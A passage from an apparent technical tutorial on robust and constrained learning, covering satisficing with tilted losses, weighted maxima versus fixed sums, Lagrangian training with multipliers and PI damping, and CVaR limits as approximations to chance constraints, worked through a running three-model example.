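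If D is the KL divergence, the results on tilting give the solution. The constraint says that no adversary who pays k per unit of divergence can push the average loss above τ. That is the same as requiring the tilted loss at t = 1/k to be at most τ. So the method selects the model whose tilted loss stays within the target up to the largest t:

| Target τ | Largest t for A | Largest t for B | Largest t for C | Selected model |
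|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | – | – | – | None |
| 0.65 | 0.13 | – | – | A |
| 0.72 | 0.29 | – | 0.96 | C |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 6.9 | 4.1 | B |

A looser target gives a more robust model, because the engineer can accept a higher mean loss in exchange for less sensitivity to change. At a target of 0.50 the method reports that no model qualifies, which ordinary DRO never does. But the target applies to the average loss under P, not to each example. At τ = 0.80, the constraint guarantees only that B's losses are at most 0.80 + log(10)/6.9, or 1.13.

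The engineer still has to choose a number. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) notes that a meaningful uncertainty set can be hard to find when the reference distribution may be inaccurate, and a target in units of loss or money may be easier to justify. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites studies in which satisficing generally outperformed robust optimisation when the settings for both were chosen by cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data). But a target chosen this way loses part of its appeal, because it no longer reflects what someone decided was acceptable.

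### Differences from a fixed weighted sum

Some criticisms of scalar objectives apply only to fixed weighted sums, where the engineer sets each goal's weight before training. Tail objectives also return one number, but their weights depend on the losses. At t = 1, tilting gives the tenth example 61% of the weight for A, 16% for C and 13% for B. A fixed sum would give that example the same weight for all three.

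This matters when the trade-off between goals isn't convex. Suppose the engineer cares about only two of the ten examples, the first and the last. A fixed sum with a weight of two thirds on the first and one third on the last selects B, while the larger of the two weighted losses selects C:

| Model | First loss | Last loss | Weighted sum | Weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
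| B | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.65 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

No choice of weights gives C the lowest weighted sum. C beats B only if the first example has more than 80% of the weight, and it beats A only if that example has less than about 77%. On a graph of the two losses, C lies slightly above the straight line between A and B, so A or B always has a lower sum. C is still a reasonable compromise, since neither A nor B beats it on both examples. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the whole trade-off curve lies above the straight line between its ends and a weighted sum can find only those two ends.

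A weighted maximum doesn't have this problem. If no other model beats a given model on every goal at once, we can weight each goal by one divided by that model's loss on it, which makes all its weighted losses 1. A model with a lower weighted maximum would need a lower loss on every goal, and by assumption no such model exists. For C, these weights are in the ratio 1/0.65 to 1/1.2, or about 65% to 35%. Lin and colleagues state the general theorem, with each loss measured from a reference point slightly below the best achievable value.

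The maximum is slow to optimise because its gradient jumps when a different goal becomes the worst. For convex problems, reaching an accuracy of ε can take about 1/ε² steps, compared with 1/ε for a smooth objective. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is exponential tilting applied to weighted goals. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks for reinforcement learning, this smooth version gave the most robust results on highly non-convex trade-offs. The smooth version needs an estimate of the best achievable value for each goal, which the benchmark updates during training.

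The advantage over fixed sums doesn't hold for every problem. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies problems that become convex after a change of variables, where fixed sums can reach every trade-off. One example is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is used in some methods of aligning language models. Even in these problems, evenly spaced weights tend to give solutions that crowd together in some parts of the trade-off curve and leave others almost empty.

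The goals may also conflict very little. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses weighted maxima to improve agent harnesses, the software through which a language model carries out tasks. In one of its searches, two harnesses offered different trade-offs at first, but by the last generation one harness was best on both goals.

An objective that reaches more trade-offs still doesn't set a limit on the losses. Under mild conditions, the weighted losses are all equal at the solution, so the weights fix the ratios between the losses. How large the losses are depends on what the model can achieve.

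### DRO as a trade-off between mean and sensitivity

A DRO score looks like a single quantity, but Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, show that for small uncertainty sets it is approximately a sum of two:

$$\text{worst-case loss}\ \approx\ \text{mean loss}+g(\rho)\times\text{sensitivity}$$

The sensitivity measures how fast the worst-case loss rises when the uncertainty set starts to grow from nothing. The function g depends on the type of set and is √ρ for χ² sets, which gives the mean-plus-standard-deviation formula derived earlier. Other sets measure the spread of the losses differently:

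| Uncertainty set | Sensitivity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | √2 × standard deviation | 1.17 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Total variation (a cap on the total change in weights) | Half the gap between largest and smallest loss | 1.45 | 0.15 | 0.275 |
| CVaR with α just below 1 | Mean minus smallest loss | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Mixture of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR minus mean | 1.35 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

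A has the lowest mean and the highest sensitivity on every measure, B has the highest mean and the lowest sensitivity, and C is in between. The choice of ρ therefore determines how much weight sensitivity gets relative to the mean. At ρ = 0.5 with a χ² set, B has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives a score of 0.85. A model with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.35 would get the same score, although the two models behave very differently.

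The third row implies that when α is just below 1, minimising CVaR penalises the distance between the mean and the best outcome, so it can reward a model for making its best results worse. Gotoh and colleagues demonstrate this with a retailer who buys stock at 2 per item, sells it at 10 and pays a penalty of 4 for each item of unmet demand. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high. The retailer minimises expected cost over 100 simulated demands by ordering 24 items.

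With a χ² set of size 1.7, the retailer orders 44, which shrinks the tail of high costs. But if no outcome's weight can be multiplied by more than 1.45, which is CVaR at α = 0.69, the retailer orders only 18, and the worst costs are higher than without any robustness. A tail objective can therefore lengthen the tail of high costs if α is too large for the problem.

In the same example, a χ² set of size 0.114 reduced the sensitivity from 211 to 190, but it also reduced the expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3. Gotoh and colleagues say that no single size is correct, because the choice depends on the decision maker and the application. They recommend plotting the mean against the sensitivity for a range of sizes and choosing from the plot. They also criticise the common practice of tuning the size ρ for the best average performance on held-out data, because this ignores sensitivity, the problem's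 other goal.

When robustness greatly reduces expected performance, changing the problem may help more than changing ρ. Gotoh and colleagues gave the retailer the option of returning unsold stock, at a price equal to the option's expected value. For an order of 44 items, this reduced sensitivity from 186 to 178 and left expected profit at 3.3.

The approximation is reliable only for small sets, except for the mixture in the last row, where it is exact at every size. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) extends it to models with uncertain parameters. The single score then combines three goals, because errors in the distribution over parameters and errors in the model of the data have separate sensitivities.

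Once the engineer has separated the mean from the sensitivity, they can set a limit on either. For example, choosing the lowest mean among models with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 selects C. This lets the engineer state the acceptable level directly, instead of choosing a ρ and finding out afterwards what it implies.

### The best case for each side

The case for a score is strongest when nobody can justify a particular limit. Suppose a fourth model, D, has nine losses of 0.1 and one of 1.01. Its mean is 0.19 and its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.555, far better than those of A, B and C. A limit of 1.0 rejects D for exceeding it by 0.01 and selects B, whose mean is four times as high. That choice is unreasonable if the engineer picked 1.0 because it was a round number. Most harms grow gradually with the size of the error, and a score can reflect that, while a limit treats losses of 1.01 and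 300 as equally unacceptable.

An unattainable limit can also harm training. Ramirez and colleagues required zero error from a network that estimated ages from photographs, which was impossible because the photographs included duplicates with conflicting labels. The network's average and largest errors were both worse than with ERM. Optimising a score would at least have directed training towards the best achievable result.

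The case for a limit is strongest when good results elsewhere can't make up for a bad one. If a loss above 1.0 means bankruptcy, D's nine excellent results don't matter and B is the right choice. If even B's worst loss means bankruptcy, none of the models should be used, but a tail objective can't rule them all out.

A limit on each example's loss also removes any reason to reduce a loss that is already low enough. Minimising the mean or the maximum always rewards a further reduction, which Ramirez and colleagues warn can lead to overfitting and overconfidence. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences with these limits, it had fewer very high losses on held-out examples than with ERM, and a lower CVaR at every level. They don't claim that limits are better in general, and they compared the model with one trained by ERM, not one trained on CVaR.

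An engineer can combine the two approaches, for instance by setting a limit on CVaR. But C would satisfy a limit of 0.94 on CVaR at α = 0.2 and B would not, so the engineer must still decide whether the requirement applies to the average of the worst cases or to each one.

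## Training under hard constraints with Lagrange multipliers

Gradient descent minimises a single number, so it can't enforce a constraint directly. A common solution in deep learning is to add each constraint to the loss, weighted by its own Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the multipliers during training. Each multiplier rises while the model violates its constraint and falls while the model meets it with room to spare.

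### One multiplier, step by step

With a limit c on the loss of every example, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(w,\lambda)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,(\ell_i(w)-c),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

An adversary who chooses the multipliers to maximise the Lagrangian can make it arbitrarily large if any loss exceeds c, by raising that loss's multiplier. If every loss is within the limit, the adversary can do no better than set the multipliers to zero, which leaves the mean loss. The best model against this adversary therefore has the lowest mean loss among those that meet the limit.

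Training alternates between two updates, with step sizes η_λ and η_w:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda_i+\eta_\lambda(\ell_i-c)\},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta_w\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\lambda_i\right)\nabla\ell_i$$

The second update is an ERM step in which example i has extra weight λᵢ. The multipliers usually start at zero, so early training is close to ERM.

Suppose training starts from model A with c = 1.0 and η_λ = 0.1. Only the tenth loss, 3.0, is above the limit. If that loss then falls as in the second column (made-up numbers), its multiplier changes like this:

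| Step | Tenth loss | Change in multiplier | Multiplier | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.2 | +0.12 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.4 | +0.04 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.04 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

ERM would have given the example a weight of 0.10 throughout. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it is still near its peak when the loss first meets the limit, and training keeps pushing the loss down for a while after that.

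The same process can choose between A, B and C. At limits of 1.0 and 1.2, only the tenth loss is too high for any of them, so only its multiplier λ matters. A has the lowest Lagrangian while λ is below 0.058, C while it is between 0.058 and 0.225, and B above that. At c = 1.0, A and C both break the limit, so λ rises until B has the lowest Lagrangian, then stops because B's tenth loss is exactly 1.0. At c = 1.2, λ stops rising as soon as C has the lowest Lagrangian. At c = 0.8, even B's tenth loss is too high, so λ never stops rising. Ramirez and colleagues point out in their *Position* paper that such endless growth is often a sign that no model can meet the constraint.

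### Multipliers and DRO's weights

DRO also raises the weight of hard examples, but its weights always add up to 1, so its adversary can raise one example's weight only by lowering others. Adding 5 to all of A's losses wouldn't change the weights in CVaR or tilting. But with a limit of 1.0, the tenth example's multiplier would grow by 0.7 per step instead of 0.2, and the other nine multipliers would start growing too.

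The group DRO update looks similar to the multiplier update, but it ends by dividing all the weights by their sum. If it updated every group at once, this division would cancel the effect of subtracting c from every loss. Lagrangian training has no such division, so c determines whether each weight rises or falls.

The lack of division also means nothing caps a multiplier. CVaR at α = 0.2 gives no example a weight above 0.5, but a multiplier on a wrongly labelled example can keep growing until that example dominates training. In one age-estimation task, Ramirez and colleagues found large multipliers on a blurred photograph, an unusually old person, and repeated photographs of one person with different labels.

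Boero and colleagues therefore cap the multipliers at some value γ. They write the constraint term as an average over the examples. For a fixed model, the adversary's best choice is then γ for every loss above c and zero for the rest, which gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-c)_+$$

This is again a scalar objective. The second sum is the one in the threshold formula for CVaR, except that the engineer sets the threshold. At c = 0.8 and γ = 1, the scores are 0.83 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.745 for C, so training selects C, which has the lowest score, even though no model meets the limit. Capping the multipliers therefore lets training exceed each limit in return for a penalty.

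### Fixed penalties

Lagrangian training with a multiplier step size of zero is equivalent to using a fixed penalty, because the weight stays at the value the engineer chose. In the running example, a penalty weight of 0.1 on the tenth loss selects C whether the engineer intended a limit of 1.0 or 1.2.

The *Position* paper argues that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Its simplest example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ c. With c = 0.5, the solution is x = 0.52, where cos x is 0.87. Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty gives

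$$\min_{0\le x\le\pi/2}\ \cos x+\mu\sin x$$

For any μ ≥ 0 this curve bends downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and μ at x = π/2. If μ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If μ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. The correct multiplier at the solution is 0.58, but fixing μ at 0.58 still gives π/2. The same problem arose in the previous section, where no weighted sum of two losses could select Model C.

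With convex functions, fixing the penalty at the correct multiplier recovers the constrained solution, but the engineer doesn't know that multiplier before solving the problem.

Plain alternating updates of the parameters and multipliers also fail on this example, either circling the solution or getting stuck at an end of the interval. Ramirez and colleagues found the solution at all eight limits they tried, but only with the damped updates described below.

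Their second example is about tuning. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half of them in class 0, and required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed penalties and as step sizes for a multiplier. Here are five of them:

| Value tried | Class 0 probability, penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Class 0 probability, multiplier | Accuracy, multiplier |
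|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes came within one percentage point of the target, but none of the penalties did. The closest penalty overshot the target, reaching 75%, and its accuracy was 74%, compared with 84% for the multiplier. The five smallest step sizes failed, including zero, which leaves the multiplier unchanged.

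In the successful runs, the multiplier ended at about 1.83, between two of the penalties tried, 1 and 2.15. The paper acknowledges that a finer search may well find a penalty that works between those values. The experiment therefore shows only that a step size is easier to tune than a penalty, which is a weaker claim than the one in the cosine example.

A third test required a network to use at most half of its connections. Searching for a penalty took seven training runs and ended with a network that used 50.5% of its connections, while earlier work had solved the problem in one run with a constraint. However, removing more connections than required barely reduced training accuracy, which was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, even the one that kept only 25% of the connections.

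Multipliers added 5.2% to the running time in the probability task and 1.6% in the connection task, about as much as the times varied between runs. Harder constraints can add far more training time. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* describes training a CIFAR-10 classifier with a limit on its loss on images altered to fool it. This took two to five times as many passes through the data as ordinary adversarial training. The multiplier rose above 200 early on and ended between 0 and 0.5, whereas a fixed penalty would have kept the same weight throughout. The researchers chose the limit by trial and error to get the robustness they wanted, so a limit with no outside justification may need as much tuning as a penalty.

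Ramirez and colleagues list five objections to their position. They accept the first, that a penalty may suit a preference, or a quantity with no clear threshold, better than a limit does. The second is that fixed penalties are convenient, and they reply that most of the usual training software can still be used with multipliers. The third is that fixed penalties are often good enough, and they reply that an acceptable trade-off isn't the same as meeting a requirement.

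The last two objections are that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model may meet a limit on the training data but break it on new data. They reply that penalties don't remove these difficulties. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers fixed penalties, but it has less force against tail objectives, which also adjust their weights during training and don't guarantee that a limit will be met.

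### A limit on every training loss

*Feasible Learning* doesn't minimise the mean loss, so the multipliers are the only weights on the examples' losses, and an example stops influencing the model once its multiplier reaches zero. For each batch, the program computes the losses, updates the corresponding multipliers, and takes a weighted gradient step. The multipliers add one stored number per training example.

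If some limits are unattainable, their multipliers grow for ever. Ramirez and colleagues avoid this with the relaxed version from the previous section, in which a loss may exceed its limit by uᵢ at a cost of (a/2)uᵢ². Working out the best uᵢ leaves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{\lambda_i(\ell_i-c)-\frac{\lambda_i^2}{2a}\right\}$$

For a fixed model, the best multiplier is a(ℓᵢ − c)₊. Substituting it gives a/2 times the sum of squared excesses, the scalar objective in the previous section. The two forms train differently because they weight examples differently. In the scalar form, an example's weight is proportional to its current excess, so it is very large for very large losses and approaches zero as the loss nears the limit. A multiplier builds up over many steps, so it also depends on earlier violations.

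The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.51:

| Training | Largest training loss | Mean test loss | Largest test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.4 | 0.30 | 12.8 | 93.2% |
| Multipliers | 5.0 | 0.34 | 14.9 | 91.8% |
| Relaxed, a = 1 | 5.7 | 0.35 | 14.1 | 91.7% |
| Relaxed, a = 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 5.3 | 92.5% |
| Squared excess | 1.7 | 0.52 | 8.8 | 88.1% |

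No method met the limit. The network trained with multipliers reached 99.7% training accuracy, so it misclassified about 150 of the 50,000 training images, and a misclassified image always has a loss above 0.51. Its largest training loss was twice that of ERM, which was trained without a limit. The squared-excess method came closest to the limit but had the lowest accuracy, and the researchers had to cut its learning rate to a tenth to avoid numerical problems.

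In theory, the value of a in the relaxed version doesn't affect which model is best, but a small value makes the multipliers shrink quickly, so training stops reducing the loss on images where it is already low enough. With a = 0.001, the largest test loss was less than half that of ERM and accuracy was less than one point lower, but the mean test loss doubled.

Ramirez and colleagues set an unattainable limit of zero in the age-estimation task, with ages rescaled to have a variance of 1. The average squared error on test photographs was 0.47 with multipliers, against 0.42 for ERM, and the largest was 12.4, against 11.1. The relaxed version with a = 0.001 reduced the average to 0.38. The harm from the unattainable limit is less certain than these figures suggest, though, because in another set of runs in the paper, also with a limit of zero, multipliers had a lower average test error than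 ERM (0.41 against 0.45). Their largest error was higher than ERM's in both sets.

The clearest gains came from language models. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Applying the relaxed version to the Llama model from the previous section reduced the largest loss on held-out pairs from 3.4 to 2.7 but raised the average loss from 0.40 to 0.42. For Zephyr, a model with 3 billion parameters, the largest loss fell from 7.4 to 5.4 and the average rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

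### Oscillation and damping

Suppose the limit in the running example is 1.1, which only B meets. When λ is above 0.225, training selects B, whose tenth loss is 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls. When λ is below 0.225, training selects C, whose tenth loss is 0.1 above the limit, so λ rises again. λ therefore never settles, and an engineer who stops training while it is below 0.225 gets C.

Neural networks change gradually, but they can oscillate too. Building on work by Platt and Barr, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes the motion of the parameters for a constraint g(w) = 0 as

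$$\ddot{w}+A\,\dot{w}+\eta_\lambda\,g(w)\,\nabla g(w)=0$$

where the dots stand for rates of change over time and A is the curvature of the Lagrangian. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The violation g pulls the parameters back like the spring, and the curvature acts as friction. In the cosine example the curvature is negative, so the "friction" speeds the motion up, which is why the plain updates fail there.

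The usual remedy is to make the multiplier respond to the trend as well as to the violation. Writing gₜ for the violation at step t, the update becomes

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda\,g_t+\omega\,(g_t-g_{t-1})\}$$

When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and lowers the multiplier. For the five losses in the first table and ω = 0.1, the multiplier would be 0.20, 0.24, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.07. It peaks before the loss reaches the limit rather than when the loss reaches it. Engineers call this rule proportional–integral (PI) control, and *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) presents a version that also includes momentum methods as special cases.

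An older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, keeps the multipliers but adds a penalty on squared violations, which supplies the missing curvature. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that, for equality constraints and matching starting points, the two remedies produce the same sequence of models if ω equals the penalty coefficient. For limits like those in this section, they converge to the same solutions when they start close enough. Both results assume a single gradient step on the model between multiplier updates.

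A large enough ω removes the oscillation near a solution, but too large a value makes training slow. The right value depends on the solution, which isn't known in advance. An engineer who switched to multipliers to avoid tuning a penalty may therefore have to tune ω instead, although a poor ω doesn't change the problem being solved.

### Near-PACC guarantees

In 2020 Chamon and Ribeiro proposed a standard for learning under constraints that allows for limited data and imperfect models. Its name is near-PACC learning, for "nearly probably approximately correct constrained". It concerns limits cᵢ on average losses. Given enough data, the trained model must with high probability satisfy

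$$|R(w)-P^*|\le\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_i[\ell_i(w)]\le c_i+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

where R(w) is the true mean loss, P* is the lowest mean loss possible within the limits, and 𝔼ᵢ is the average over the population that constraint i covers. More data can make ε as small as desired, but ε₀ is fixed. It is small if the model is flexible enough to imitate any mixture of the predictions it can make, as a very wide neural network is.

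*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* proves that a solution based on multipliers can meet this standard even when the losses aren't convex. Under standard conditions, each limit holds up to a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of examples for that constraint. A limit that protects a small group is therefore less certain to hold than one that covers everybody, because it has fewer examples. The error in the mean loss also grows with the size of the multipliers, so strict limits make it harder to get close to the best possible mean.

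The theorem guarantees only that some model with the lowest Lagrangian meets the standard, and training may return a different one. With a limit of 1.1 and λ = 0.225, B and C both have a Lagrangian of 0.7275, but only B is feasible. B's mean is 0.75, so the Lagrangian also understates the lowest feasible mean by 0.0225, which is the duality gap. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) stresses that when there is a gap, even the best multipliers can't certify that a model is feasible or nearly optimal.

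One workaround is to save the model from every training step and pick one at random for each prediction. The limits then hold on average, up to small errors. An equal mixture of B and C has an average tenth loss of exactly 1.1 and a mean of 0.7275, lower than B's. Such a mixture may be acceptable when the limit applies to an overall error rate, but not when every prediction must stay within 1.1, because half of the predictions come from C, which exceeds it.

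Another method, the augmented Lagrangian, closes the duality gap under certain technical conditions and so removes ε₀, as Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) prove in *AL-CoLe*. They tested it on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, with limits on how much predictions may change when a person's recorded sex or race does. Switching the recorded sex changed 7.6% of the final model's predictions with ordinary multipliers and 1.5% with the augmented Lagrangian, which also gave slightly higher accuracy. The proof assumes that training can get arbitrarily close to the global minimum for given multipliers, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

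### Limits that hold in training and fail on new data

Sampling error can make constrained training choose the worse model. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* gives an example with two candidate models and two constraints. The better model meets both limits exactly, so in any finite sample, chance pushes it slightly over one limit or the other. Training then rejects it and picks the other model, which has twice the loss. More data doesn't help, because the better model remains on the boundary. Loosening the limits slightly would allow the better model, but might also allow models that violate the original limits.

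Constraints that must hold for every input are harder still, because the rarest inputs can determine the answer. Boero and colleagues give an example in which a number θ should be as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any x that can occur. Since x can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the correct answer is 0. Training on a sample sets θ to the smallest x in it. If x is spread evenly, the smallest of a million values is about 0.000001. But if the chance of a value below v is roughly e^(−1/v), small values are so rare that the smallest of a million is about 0.07. Since the distribution is unknown, there is no general rule for how much data is enough.

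In this example, all the multiplier weight belongs on x = 0, an input that no sample contains. More generally, a very large multiplier marks a region that strongly affects the solution but rarely appears in the data. Boero and colleagues prove that capping the multipliers improves the guarantee on unseen data but lets the model violate some constraints.

This method was tested on a classifier that predicts whether a given team of language-model agents will solve a programming problem. Most of the training problems came from the MBPP collection, and far fewer came from HumanEval. The multipliers were larger for HumanEval, although the method was not set up to favour it. With capped multipliers, test accuracy on HumanEval was 10% higher than with ERM in relative terms, and on MBPP it was 0.7% lower. Without the cap, nearly all test losses were below 1.5.

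The CIFAR-10 results were much worse, with the largest test loss reaching 14.9 against a limit of 0.51. When a network can fit almost every training image, as this one could, limits on training losses have little influence on losses for new images, for the reasons given in the section on group DRO. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that few methods directly address this gap between training and test losses.

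### How hard the constraints are

In Lagrangian training, "hard" describes the requirement, not the training process, which allows violations throughout. The method depends on violations because a multiplier can't rise from zero until the model breaks the limit. Violations can also remain at the end. In the classification task with a 70% target, five of the 15 successful runs finished slightly short, the lowest at 69.93%. An engineer with a strict legal minimum of 70% would have to set a slightly higher target and check the result.

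Other methods enforce a limit by construction. Projection moves the parameters back to the nearest permitted values after each update. Engineers can also design the model so that it can't break the limit whatever its parameters are, for instance with a final layer that allows only certain outputs. That restriction holds for every input, including kinds that never appeared in the data. Ramirez and colleagues recommend projection and such designs over multipliers when the constraint has a suitable structure.

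Most limits on losses don't have that structure. A program can't project onto the set of models whose average loss over a population is below c, because it can't compute that average without knowing the distribution. A limit on each individual loss raises a different problem, because the loss depends on the correct label.

With two classes, the model's final layer can enforce such a limit. A cross-entropy of at most 1.0 requires a probability of at least 37% for the correct label. A layer that keeps both probabilities between 37% and 63% guarantees this for any input and either label, but it also prevents the loss from falling below 0.46, however easy the example. With three or more classes, the layer would have to give each class at least 37%, which adds up to more than 100%. A guarantee would then require knowing the correct label in advance, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

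## Tail measures used as constraints

An engineer who can't guarantee a limit on every single loss can still limit a summary of the losses, and that summary may be a tail measure. What to measure and whether to minimise it or limit it are separate choices:

| | Minimise it | Limit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | ERM | Reinforcement learning with a budget for the average cost |
| **Tail** | Training on CVaR | Reinforcement learning with a limit on CVaR |

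The general formulation in Rahimian and Mehrotra's *Distributionally Robust Optimization* allows a mean or a risk measure in either the objective or the constraints, so the two can measure different things. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, maximise a portfolio's expected return subject to limits on CVaR. In the running example, minimising the mean subject to a limit on CVaR at α = 0.2 selects A if the limit is 2.0 and C if it is 1.0, while no model meets a limit of 0.9.

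A limit on the mean can leave the tail almost unconstrained. In safe reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error, and unsafe behaviour adds to the total cost of each episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest. Its mean cost of 10 is well under a budget of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

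In tests of five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on mean cost, so the result is only partly about tails. The clearest case of hidden tail risk is an algorithm with a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139.

### Chance constraints

The most direct limit on the tail is a chance constraint, which caps the probability that the loss exceeds c:

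$$\Pr(\ell>c)\le\alpha$$

Such a chance constraint is the same as requiring the VaR to be at most c. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) considers it particularly useful when failure is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes it as a compromise for cases where enforcing the limit on every possible input is too costly or impossible.

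They also explain why chance constraints are hard to optimise. Sometimes the only way to check one is to simulate many cases, which takes a lot of computation when α is small. The set of feasible models may also be non-convex. In the earlier three-example case, two settings of the parameters each put a loss of 3 on a single example, and the setting halfway between them gives two losses of 1.5. With c = 1 and α = 1/3, the first two settings are feasible but the midpoint isn't, because two of its three losses exceed 1.

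The share of violations is also hard to reduce by gradient descent, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, a loss that falls from 3.0 to 2.0 still counts as one violation of a limit of 1.0.

A loss that ignores the permitted violations can also produce strange models. Probabilistically robust learning requires a classifier to be right on all but a fraction p of random small changes to an input. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) shows that the original version of this method can assign zero loss to an input the classifier gets wrong, provided the classifier is right on nearly all nearby inputs. Replacing VaR with CVaR changes the loss to min(1, e/p), where e is the share of changes that lead to an error. If p is 0.1 and e is 0.01, the loss is 0.1 instead of zero.

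### Why a limit on CVaR is enough

If CVaR at α is at most c, then at most a fraction α of losses exceeds c. To prove this, take any threshold η below c. Every loss above c exceeds η by more than c − η, so

$$\Pr(\ell>c)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}(\ell-\eta)_+}{c-\eta}$$

Now let η be the best threshold in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Since CVaR is at most c,

$$\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}(\ell-\eta)_+\le c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}(\ell-\eta)_+\le\alpha(c-\eta)$$

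The left side of the last inequality can't be negative, so η is at most c. If η is below c, the two inequalities together imply that the probability of a loss above c is at most α. If η equals c, the average excess over c is zero, so no loss exceeds c.

The converse is false. Only one of A's ten losses exceeds 1.0, so A meets a chance constraint with c = 1.0 and α = 0.2, but its CVaR is 1.95. With the same c and α, different requirements lead to different choices:

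| Requirement | Models that meet it | Lowest mean among them |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20% of losses above 1.0 | A, B, C | A |
| CVaR at most 1.0 | B, C | C |
| Entropic value-at-risk at most 1.0 | B | B |
| Every loss at most 1.0 | B | B |

Nemirovski and Shapiro call a condition like the CVaR limit a convex conservative approximation. Every model that meets it also satisfies the original chance constraint, and the feasible set is convex when the losses are convex in the parameters. They build a family of such conditions by replacing the step function, which is 0 when the loss is within its limit and 1 when it is not, with a convex function that lies on or above it. CVaR corresponds to the lowest function in this family, up to scaling, so it excludes the fewest acceptable models. An exponential function gives the stricter limit on entropic value-at-risk, which they develop because it is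 easier to compute for some sums of independent random quantities.

The proof that a limit on CVaR guarantees the chance constraint applies to the distribution used to compute CVaR. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that this guarantee may not hold when CVaR is estimated from a sample.

### What the approximation costs

*Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that CVaR approximations are often too conservative in practice and give much worse objective values than more exact methods. Deo and Murthy worked out how large this loss in objective value is as α approaches zero in the supply-planning problems they study.

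With light-tailed demand, the relative extra cost vanishes. With heavy tails, where the chance of demand above z falls like z^(−γ), the CVaR solution costs more by a factor of

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{-r}$$

where r describes how the required supply grows with demand. If the two grow in proportion, r is 1, so the factor is 1.5 for γ = 3 and 2 for γ = 2. It reflects the gap between the two measures. For a tail of this shape, CVaR is γ/(γ − 1) times VaR far out in the tail, while for a normal distribution the ratio approaches 1.

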